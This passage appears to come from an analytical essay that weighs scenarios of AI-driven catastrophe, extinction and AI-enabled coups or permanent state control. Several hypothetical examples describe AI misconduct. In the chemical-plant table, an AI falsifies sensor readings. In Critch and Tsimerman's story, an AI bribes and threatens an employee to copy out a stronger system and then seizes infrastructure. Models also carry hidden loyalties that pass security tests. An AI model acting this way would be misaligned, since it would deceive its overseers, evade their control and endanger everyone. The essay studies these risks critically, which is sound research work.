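The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts two paths to catastrophe. On the *decisive* path, one superintelligent system takes control of resources and infrastructure so quickly that nothing can stop it. On the *accumulative* path, many AI systems cause smaller harms to markets, politics and public trust. These harms reinforce one another until a modest shock can cause society to collapse permanently.

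Stix and colleagues describe a similar path to loss of control, in which AI systems gradually gain access, resources and permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a malfunction could be enough to cause a disaster. They think malfunctions would still sometimes happen even if developers knew how to give AI the right goals.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split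 into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Because of years of disinformation, few people trust official instructions, which slows repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions depart from normal. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

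The scenario contains all four stages, and it shows how separate harms could weaken the response to a single crisis. It gives weaker support to Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest shock would be enough to cause collapse. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a historic disaster even without the earlier damage, so it is unclear how much that damage contributed to the collapse. A better test would start with a small regional blackout and show why a society weakened in these ways could not recover from it.

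Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Countries can also use these connections to send each other help, such as vaccines, loans and spare parts.

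Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex, but sees this as a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early signs of instability. The theory doesn't yet specify how much accumulated harm would be too much, so almost any period of bad news could count as evidence that collapse is approaching. Kasirzadeh leaves thresholds to later work and recommends computer simulations to refine the theory.

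### Bales on interacting harms

Bales defends a related idea, the *polycrisis*, in which several harms interact and make each other worse. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes that AI improves rapidly and spreads through the economy and the military, but sets aside the most dramatic possibilities. Bales also assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent seeks unlimited resources. Readers who doubt stories about superintelligent machines can therefore still take the argument seriously.

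The evidence is strongest for the first part. Bales lists harms from deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and biological weapons. Accidents and falling wages could do harm without anyone intending it. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, language models had only basic hacking abilities. By September 2026, Biddle recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests.

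The second part is plausible for some pairs of harms. For example, false rumours about a vaccine would cause more deaths during an epidemic started with an engineered virus than in an ordinary year. But other pairs might partly offset each other. If forged videos become so common that people stop believing any video, each new forgery persuades fewer people, although real videos also become less convincing.

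The third part is the hardest to support. Suppose two harms would do 10 and 5 units of damage separately but 30 together. The interaction doubles the total, but if an existential catastrophe starts at 1,000 units, 30 is still far below that threshold. Bales also chooses to focus on futures in which AI's harms outweigh benefits such as better cyber defence, and so gives little weight to things that might limit the total damage.

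### A numerical model of shocks up to 2075

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), Undheim and Ahmad try to estimate how many disasters would have to occur together to put the world on a path towards extinction. They wrote five stories about the period to 2075: a climate disaster, a world war, a technological boom that ends in collapse, runaway AI, and synthetic organisms that escape into the wild.

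They then chose 19 indicators with usable historical data, covering science and technology, government, the economy, society, the environment and health. They had wanted more than 60, but the data were too poor or overlapped too much. They extended the historical trends to 2075 and changed the growth rates to fit each story. A "medium" shock changed an indicator's growth rate by 30 percent and a "high" one by 50 percent. They based the length of a crisis on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects last about ten years and are worst in the first five to seven.

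Next they combined the stories, joining runaway AI with the escaped organisms, runaway AI with the climate disaster, and the boom and collapse with both the climate disaster and a breakdown of government. In a final "monster" scenario, everything went wrong, and they multiplied the damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3.

In the single-disaster scenarios, the world economy usually recovered within about 25 years. The world war was the worst. Output fell to 80 percent below its 2025 level in 2070 and had barely returned to the 2025 level by 2075. When several disasters struck close together around the middle of the period, the economy did not recover by 2075.

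This result depends heavily on the assumptions. For a single disaster, Undheim and Ahmad mostly assumed slower growth. For combined disasters, they assumed negative growth and almost no rebound before 2075. If a "high" shock halved the growth rate of a hypothetical economy growing by 3 percent a year, the economy would still be 45 percent larger after 25 years. If it shrank by 3 percent a year instead, it would lose more than half its size. The lack of recovery is therefore largely an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

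The paper also gives different answers to its main question. The abstract refers to three to five disasters with a modest interaction effect. According to the discussion, severe effects appeared only after five to seven disasters if two together did twice the damage of one, or after fewer if the disasters amplified one another. The conclusion gives "two or more". These figures partly reflect different assumptions about interaction, so quoting any single number as the finding would be misleading.

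The model also does not simulate extinction. It has no estimates of deaths, and the authors acknowledge that even the monster scenario did not take humanity all the way to extinction. Economic output is a particularly poor guide to disasters involving AI. In the runaway AI scenario, AI systems and their human allies take over key institutions and output rises steeply, so someone watching only output would think things were going well.

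The model's attention to timing is still useful. If a society needs ten years to recover from a disaster, it will be much weaker when a second one strikes after three years than after thirty. Planners can act on this without trusting the model's numbers, for instance by refilling emergency stocks quickly after each crisis.

### Jedlička's "social singularity"

None of these models gives much weight to people who might fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this the main objection to gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's. Jedlička argues that these scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline.

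Jedlička lists several social processes that could change how events unfold. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Workers who lose their jobs may organize against AI, while those who earn a living from it defend it. Early choices can become hard to reverse. Europe, China and the United States may adopt AI at different speeds. People may also grow attached to AI companions, or resent taking instructions from AI systems.

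Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean an abrupt social change caused by the expectation that AI is about to reach a decisive threshold. The expectation becomes strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, perhaps before AI reaches the threshold. A prediction of AI takeover could then prove false because it frightened people into preventing the takeover.

Jedlička is wrong to suggest that conflict is absent from Kasirzadeh's account. The perfect storm includes protests, riots and wars. Elsewhere the paper describes citizens resisting surveillance, and its diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries. But the resistance leads to more surveillance, and the riots add to the chaos. Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out conflict that leads to reform, such as a strike that wins new safety rules or voters electing a government that breaks up the AI companies.

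Including conflict would not necessarily make the scenarios less frightening. Jedlička accepts that upheavals can end in decades of repression, and that the future might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived.

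Biddle describes how, after the companies disclosed the break-ins in 2026, legislators proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development, and campaigners demonstrated in London. Much of this alarm was about what future systems might do, which fits Jedlička's claim that expectations about a technology can change politics before it arrives. But proposals and protests fall short of redirecting the technology, and Jedlička does not specify how much change would count as a social singularity.

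The false report about the Chinese ship drew far less reaction than the break-ins, according to Biddle, Gebru and Bender, although this clerical error had brought two nuclear powers closer to a confrontation and soldiers were waiting to act on it. The public reacted more to the break-ins, which people could picture as the start of a machine revolt. Public alarm may therefore be an unreliable way to stop failures from spreading. Problems that accumulate slowly would be even harder to notice, because there may be no incident to protest about for years.

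## What would have to go wrong for the chain to end in extinction?

A chain of failures can bring down governments, power grids and food supplies and still leave people alive. Humans live in big cities and on remote islands, and some already get by without much of the technology a cascade would destroy. Showing that a cascade would cause extinction therefore takes more than showing that it would cause a catastrophe. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, one must explain both why nobody stopped the process in time and why nobody anywhere survived or adapted.

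Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Their working hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer summarized the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than a thousand, the disease would have to kill about 99.99999 percent. The team concluded that even all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction, because there are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. Ordinary climate change would still leave people somewhere to live, even if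 only near the poles.

The team could not rule out two other routes. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, though something would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. And some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, so enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. In the first case something has to pursue the survivors, and in the second the whole planet becomes unlivable. Most accounts of extinction need one or the other. (A third possibility, that people stop having children, gets less attention.)

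Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would have to do to cause extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant weapons or factories, hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team judged that an AI that didn't do all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios it examined could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

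The Rotterdam figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before, but the Observatory is right that taking control is much easier than killing everyone. Even so, control only makes extinction possible. The German occupiers had no plan to kill the whole Dutch population, and an AI in control would still need a reason to kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests it might do so because survivors could become clever opponents or build rival AIs. A commenter replies that an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50 percent than to 99. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also expects a large share of humanity to die if AIs with the wrong goals take over, but considers literal extinction unlikely.

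The same notes add that moderate disagreements about the death toll should not change most people's plans much. That makes sense if the takeover is permanent, since the survivors would already have lost control of their future.

### Critch and Tsimerman's five classes

People who warn about extinction often hear the question "But how?" The AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote a set of answers. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use *omnicide* to mean an event that kills all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. An intention to kill only some people counts if nearly everyone dies as a result. They tell one story for each class:

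- **No intention to kill.** Robots gain legal rights, take over almost all work and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so farmland disappears and most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects.
- **States.** Countries that no longer need one another's trade hand their defence to drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation. One border violation sets off a counterattack that crosses a deeper line, and so on. The machines keep fighting while populations die, until the war has killed almost everyone.
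- **Institutions.** A robotics company fighting its government releases a deadly disease and keeps the vaccine for its own staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die.
- **Individuals.** Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed the flaws from their plan. The real attack and the conflicts that follow kill most or all people.
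- **AI.** A social media AI uses a bribe and a hint of violence to get an employee to copy a more general system for it. The two AIs seize the internet and many of the world's robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and keep the survivors entertained. Once their economy no longer needs people, they harvest all living things as raw material.

Only the last story clearly ends with everyone dead. In the third, the vaccinated staff should survive the disease. The authors' definition allows for some survivors, but "almost all" covers a wide range of outcomes. A disaster that spared one person in a thousand would leave about eight million people, far more than Vermeer's minimum.

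The first and last stories also cast doubt on Vermeer's claim that extinction would have to be the AI's goal. Killing everyone with weapons requires targeting the survivors, but people can also die because machines take the land they live on. Vermeer's team studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, and did not analyze a slow takeover of the world's farmland.

Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity has to avoid all five classes to survive. This is true by definition, but it matters in practice because preventing one class may not prevent another. For example, catching every terrorist would not help people whose farmland had been turned into a solar park.

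### Critch's stories with nobody to blame

Critch had already told several stories like the first one. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies buy AI tools that do managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction and manufacturing, trade more and more with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it.

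For a long time people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Competition law offers no remedy, because its test is harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can live.

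Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries give way or lose influence. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever takes each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member.

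Shutting down a single AI company might therefore achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure itself, as well as giving each AI system better goals.

The same idea applies to war. Suppose two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically after a false alarm. In another, people decide, but they have orders to retaliate and the AI has given them false information. Everyone dies in both versions. Adding a human decision-maker doesn't help much if policy already dictates the decision. A slower war might help, because others would have a chance to make peace.

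These stories are more convincing about how people could lose control than about how the last person would die. The production web would have to ruin land, water or air everywhere, including places with nothing worth mining. If the war is nuclear, extinction would conflict with the RAND team's conclusion that even the full arsenal would probably leave survivors. The false alarm is also less likely for now. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, the RAND researchers found that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, though this could change if militaries build AI into the launch decision.

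### Six barriers

The previous stages of a cascade describe how harm spreads. Sienicki and Sienicki also list six barriers that could stop the spread when an AI does something its designers did not intend. This table uses an invented example in which a company trains an AI to run chemical plants and rewards it for high output at low cost.

| Barrier | How it fails in the example |
|---|---|
| Alignment (giving the AI the right goals) | The AI learns to save money by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas and reporting clean readings |
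| Evaluation | Testers watch the AI at one plant, where it cannot alter the sensors, and see nothing wrong |
| Containment | The company lets the AI buy equipment and open new plants, because this is profitable |
| Governance | Regulators see strange readings in the atmosphere, but each country fears that strict rules would drive the plants abroad |
| Intervention | Millions of people now need the plants' fertilizer and medicines, so officials keep postponing a shutdown |
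| Preservation or recovery | The gas stays in the air for centuries, and nobody can build a shelter that supports people for that long |

The company in this example gives the AI the access it needs, so the AI never has to escape. Officials can switch it off but are afraid to. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization can keep the legal authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to manage without it. Even a prompt shutdown would not remove the gas the plants had already released.

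This chain would probably break early. Vermeer estimates that making Earth uninhabitable would take a few hundred megatons of such gases, somewhat less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year. Production on that scale would be very hard to hide from scientists who measure the atmosphere, and governments would have strong reasons to act well before extinction.

Other chains would meet the barriers in a different order or avoid some of them. If a murderer asks an AI for help and the AI obeys, alignment in the narrow sense of following instructions has not failed. Evaluation can also succeed without preventing a release, if testers find a danger but the company releases the system anyway because it expects its competitors to release theirs.

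The sixth barrier works differently for extinction than for the other endpoints. Survivors may be able to rebuild a collapsed state, but extinction is irreversible, so protection has to work while enough people are still alive to sustain a population.

### Fewer catastrophes but the same risk

In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, catastrophes contribute p × (1 − Q) to existential risk, where p is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint afterwards. The first five barriers mainly lower p, although quick intervention can also save people during a catastrophe. The sixth barrier raises Q.

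A policy can change both numbers at once, with confusing results. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Without any new policy, 100 of them contain a catastrophe, and in five of those the loss is permanent. The figures in this table are invented.

| Policy | Futures with a catastrophe | Of these, permanent | p | Q | Existential probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.5% |
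| Backup power for cities | 50 | 5 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Stocked shelters in remote places | 100 | 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Stricter limits on AI agents | 39 | 4 | 3.9% | 0.90 | 0.4% |

Backup power halves the number of catastrophes but leaves the existential risk at 0.5 percent, because it prevents only disasters from which people would have recovered. It would still be an excellent policy, since it might save millions of lives. The shelters prevent no catastrophes but remove four-fifths of the existential risk.

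The limits on AI agents prevent 60 recoverable catastrophes and one permanent one, so the total risk falls. Q also falls, from 0.95 to 0.90, and someone who looked only at Q might conclude that society had become worse at recovering. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging a policy by Q alone.

The permanent cases include collapse and disempowerment. If only one of these five cases were an extinction, the extinction risk without any policy would be 0.1 percent. Estimating extinction risk alone requires a separate estimate of the chance that some people survive, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't give numbers for any of these quantities. The table also omits extinctions without a preceding catastrophe, such as a decline in births that never reverses. Critch and Tsimerman leave out this possibility too, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent.

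### Barriers that fail together

Six barriers sound like a lot of protection. In another invented example, each barrier fails 55 percent of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that all six fail is

0.55⁶ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shock that defeats all six at once. Without the shock, each barrier fails half the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail becomes

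0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.114, or 11.4 percent.

This is about four times as high, even though each barrier is as reliable as before, with an overall failure rate of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5, or 55 percent. An inspector who tested the barriers one at a time could not tell which situation society was in.

Adding another barrier helps less if the same shock can defeat it along with the others. If the barriers fail independently, a seventh cuts the chance that all of them fail from 2.8 to 1.5 percent. With the shared shock, a seventh barrier that the shock also defeats cuts that chance only from 11.4 to 10.7 percent. A seventh barrier that fails half the time whether or not the shock occurs cuts it to 5.7 percent.

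A developer might create such a shared weakness by using the same AI model to test a new system, monitor it and advise the staff who can switch it off, so that one blind spot affects all three. The competitive pressure in Critch's stories could also weaken several barriers at once by leading developers to shorten their tests, customers to give AI more access and governments to relax their rules. Vermeer's proposals include fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better monitoring for pandemics. These would still help if every safeguard inside the AI companies had failed.

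Dependence between barriers can also make people safer. If a failed test becomes public and frightens regulators into action, the failure of one barrier strengthens another. The probability that all the barriers fail could then be lower than the 2.8 percent that independence implies.

### Too many steps, or too good a story?

Multiplying the chances of a long series of failures usually gives a small number, which can be too small. One mistake is to use an average failure rate for every step. In the example with the shared shock, each barrier fails 55 percent of the time overall. But once five have failed, the shock has probably happened, and the sixth has an 89 percent chance of failing too.

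Another mistake is to calculate the chance of one route and treat it as the total. Suppose there are 20 six-step routes to extinction, each with a 1 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that the world takes at least one of them is about 18 percent. If all 20 always occurred together, it would be only 1 percent, so the total depends on how much the routes overlap as well as how many there are. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a related complaint that the RAND study examined three methods of killing everyone, although an advanced AI might find others. Critch's variations on the production web support this objection, since blocking one version could leave the others open. They are only stories, though, and being easy to write doesn't make any of them likely.

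The opposite worry is that a vivid story makes extinction seem more likely than it is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments for such scenarios are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that some accounts of future AI are more detailed than the evidence justifies.

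Vague warnings don't satisfy critics. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* (2024), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the shortage of concrete and realistic scenarios among the general reasons for doubt. ABC News reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Each step added to meet the demand for detail also makes a scenario less probable.

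Analysts can avoid part of this problem by estimating the probability of a class of events instead of a single story. Critch and Tsimerman's five classes suit this purpose because they cover every case and an event that fits several classes is counted only in the first that matches, so the five probabilities add up to the total. The drone war might have a tiny chance of happening as written, but the chance that some conflict between states kills everyone is larger. The estimates would still be guesses, but they would not depend on whether a writer had chosen drones or missiles.

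AI Impacts also records the argument that extinction should start with a very low probability because it is so rare. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that natural disasters seldom kill everyone, but weaker evidence about new dangers that people create. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on possible causes, counts AI among those dangers and adds that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened today.

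## How could the chain end in excessive state control?

Unlike human extinction, rule by a government that people cannot check, correct or replace has happened many times. The twentieth century's worst regimes, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians, according to economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Caplan calls these regimes totalitarian because they tried to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. People resist this, so the regimes made terrible threats and carried them out on a huge scale.

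Caplan thinks totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. A ruler who didn't try to control what people believe could therefore be less brutal and still be impossible to remove, which would also count as excessive state control.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that wants to last indefinitely must first come to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing both.

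### Why past tyrannies ended

In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. They hardly count as a global catastrophic risk if they were short-lived by nature, but if it was luck, future tyrants could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

Hitler's regime lost a war to *foreign rivals*. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal through *succession*. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan argues that these two checks work together. A regime that wants to last must choose successors who still believe in it, but future leaders lose faith when they see how people live in freer countries. If the regime shields them from foreign influence, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan therefore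 fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

AI might solve the succession problem in dictatorships. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that rulers could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Longer lives for dictators would delay succession. But if a ruler's AI systems kept governing after the ruler died, nobody could correct them, and excessive state control would have become disempowerment.

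Current state use of AI provides more evidence about *revolt* than about any other check. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China buy facial recognition technology in response to unrest and that these purchases quell it. China also exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. This is good evidence that AI can help an existing autocracy keep order, but much weaker evidence that it could turn a healthy democracy into an autocracy.

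*Defection* occurs when officials or soldiers refuse to do what a ruler needs. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Facial recognition would not have helped the plotters much, because they needed people to obey them.

Tyrannies also suffer from *poor information*. Officials hide bad news from a ruler who punishes it, and central planners struggle to find out what people need. AI could combine millions of reports that no planner has time to read. But Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), point out that much economic knowledge is in people's heads and is revealed only when they choose between goods at different prices. An AI planner would still have to get hold of it. AI might even leave rulers worse informed. In two of Martin's scenarios, the propaganda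 tools a government builds to use on others also distort its own decisions. But a badly informed regime can survive for a long time if it has no better-informed rival.

### A coup that needs very few people

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives these people some power. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, and describe three ways a small group could take advantage of this.

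One route is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly obey one leader. For example, a country might rush robots and drones into its army because a rival is doing the same. The president insists that the machines put presidential orders above the law. Other loyal systems replace civil servants and help watch opponents, censor the press and spread propaganda. The president then cancels an election, and the machines block the roads to parliament. Workers go on strike, but AI does their jobs. Later the president replaces the human allies who supported the coup, because they are no longer needed.

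A *secret loyalty* is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy robots that share the allegiance, pass every security test and later carry out a coup. If AI had already replaced the company's engineers, no other human would need to know. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but passing a loyalty through several generations and past military inspectors would be much harder.

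The last way is *exclusive access* to the strongest models. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run one million to ten billion AI workers. A few executives or officials who kept the best models for themselves could have them design weapons, hack into the army's robots, look for gaps in the constitution or install secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

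Replacing people with loyal machines can make a coup easier because fewer people are left who could refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a coup needs 50 officers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If machines replace 47 of them, the chance that the other three go along is about 86 percent.

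Machines could also refuse to help with a coup, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to do so and to follow the law. But copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a thousand robots might provide no more protection than one officer. If the model has a 60 percent chance of refusing, the coup has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, however many copies the army runs.

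Buying from three suppliers whose models decide independently would cut a coup's chance of success to about 6 percent (0.4³) if the plotters needed all three. But coups have often needed only a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If any one supplier's robots could take the capital while the rest stood by, the chance would rise to 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers and also making sure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Without that limit, adding suppliers could make a coup more likely to succeed.

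The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The assumption about robots is the easier to doubt, because a robot army would take time to build and be difficult to hide. But even without one, a leader could use AI for legal advice, propaganda and political strategy to weaken a democracy from within.

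The people who seize control might not intend to become tyrants. In Martin's "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company secretly builds a superintelligent AI that obeys it. The company fears that a less careful competitor will soon do the same, so it takes control of the world. It sets up a surveillance network to prevent an AI disaster, but over the years it uses the network to suppress dissent. Martin doubts that a company could keep such a project secret or would be willing to carry it out.

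Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that other countries could stop a successful coup in one country from becoming permanent, unless they had signed treaties promising not to interfere. A coup in the country that led the world in AI would be more dangerous, because its new rulers might go on to dominate everyone else.

### Emergency powers that never end

The other route to excessive state control doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover. Suppose an AI system that has escaped its owner's control shuts down hospitals in several cities. An elected government asks parliament for six months of power to read private messages and detain suspects without trial. Parliament agrees, and most voters support the decision.

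Six months later the system still has not been contained, so parliament renews the powers. By now the police also rely on the messages to investigate ordinary crimes. Journalists' sources stop calling, and opposition politicians worry about what the government has read. The next renewal passes more easily, and after a few years few members would still dare to vote against one.

The length of each term matters less than what happens between votes. If parliament has a 20 percent chance of ending the powers every six months, the chance that they last ten years is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. But suppose each renewal halves the chance that the next vote will end them, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. The chance that they last ten years is then

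0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

The chance that the powers last forever is also about 65 percent, because they are very unlikely to end after the first few votes. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if the powers intimidate the people who vote on renewal.

Governments have sometimes kept emergency powers and sometimes given them up. After the Reichstag fire in 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree, and the decree stayed in force until the regime fell. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 because of the war and abolished them in 1952.

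Martin's version of this route, "Freedom in Security", begins with near misses involving out-of-control AI. A successor to NATO forms in 2035 to protect its members. Small groups then use AI to carry out mass attacks with biological, cyber and autonomous weapons, and frightened governments adopt a "necessary temporary surveillance state" that becomes permanent. Martin cites the growth of the American security state after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that governments react this way. But the United States continued to hold competitive elections, which is evidence that this reaction has limits.

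Martin doubts the last step, from heavy surveillance to totalitarian rule. Courts, interest groups and the public would resist it, and Martin considers wider police powers or narrower rights to free speech much more likely. Some extra surveillance might be justified if the weapons were dangerous enough, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when a government had gone too far.

Martin scores five totalitarianism scenarios out of ten for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of ten means certain existential catastrophe.

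| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China gains a huge lead in AI, becomes totalitarian and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | An alliance spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | Democracies make temporary surveillance permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Automation leaves most people poor and powerless | 6 | 4 |
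| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | An AI company takes over the world to prevent a disaster | 3 | 4 |

The most plausible of these scenarios, "Let Them Eat Cake", involves no coup or emergency. AI gradually takes over most jobs, a tiny elite owns the companies, and everyone else lives on a small basic income. Because machines also do the policing, the poor have no way to threaten the elite. Martin notes that the economy would be so much larger that even a little redistribution would prevent the poverty, so the scenario depends on governments being powerless or captured by the rich.

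### Would the rich still need democracy?

According to Carvalho, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots, strikes and revolution, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. Carvalho argues that if AI and robots did the work and the policing, elites would lose both reasons to support schools, hospitals and elections.

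They might also become very hard to tax. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and much of what it buys. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots, which then grow its food, clean its house and sew its clothes. This would leave no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho adds that even feudal lords depended on the peasants, stewards and blacksmiths around them.

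Carvalho presents this as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone could run would make wealth less concentrated. But it would not make human labour necessary again, so elites could still lose interest in everyone else's welfare.

Goldstein and Salib think democracy could cope with concentrated ownership of AI labour. Their argument uses *selectorate theory*, which starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs a few hundred supporters can tax everyone else and buy those supporters' loyalty with private favours. A democratic leader needs about half the voters, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools. If one company came to own all the AI labour, a leader could easily win an election by promising to tax or seize it and share out the money. On this view, extreme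 concentration makes redistribution more popular because fewer people would lose from it.

Some writers argue that a government living on taxes from AI would ignore its citizens, as a Gulf monarchy living on oil can. Goldstein and Salib reply that such monarchies own the oil and need few citizens to extract it, whereas citizens who owned AI could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production. They add that Norway has great resource wealth and a responsive government. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and it still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers. Its case is evidence that democracy can survive sudden wealth, but weak evidence about a country whose government no longer needs people.

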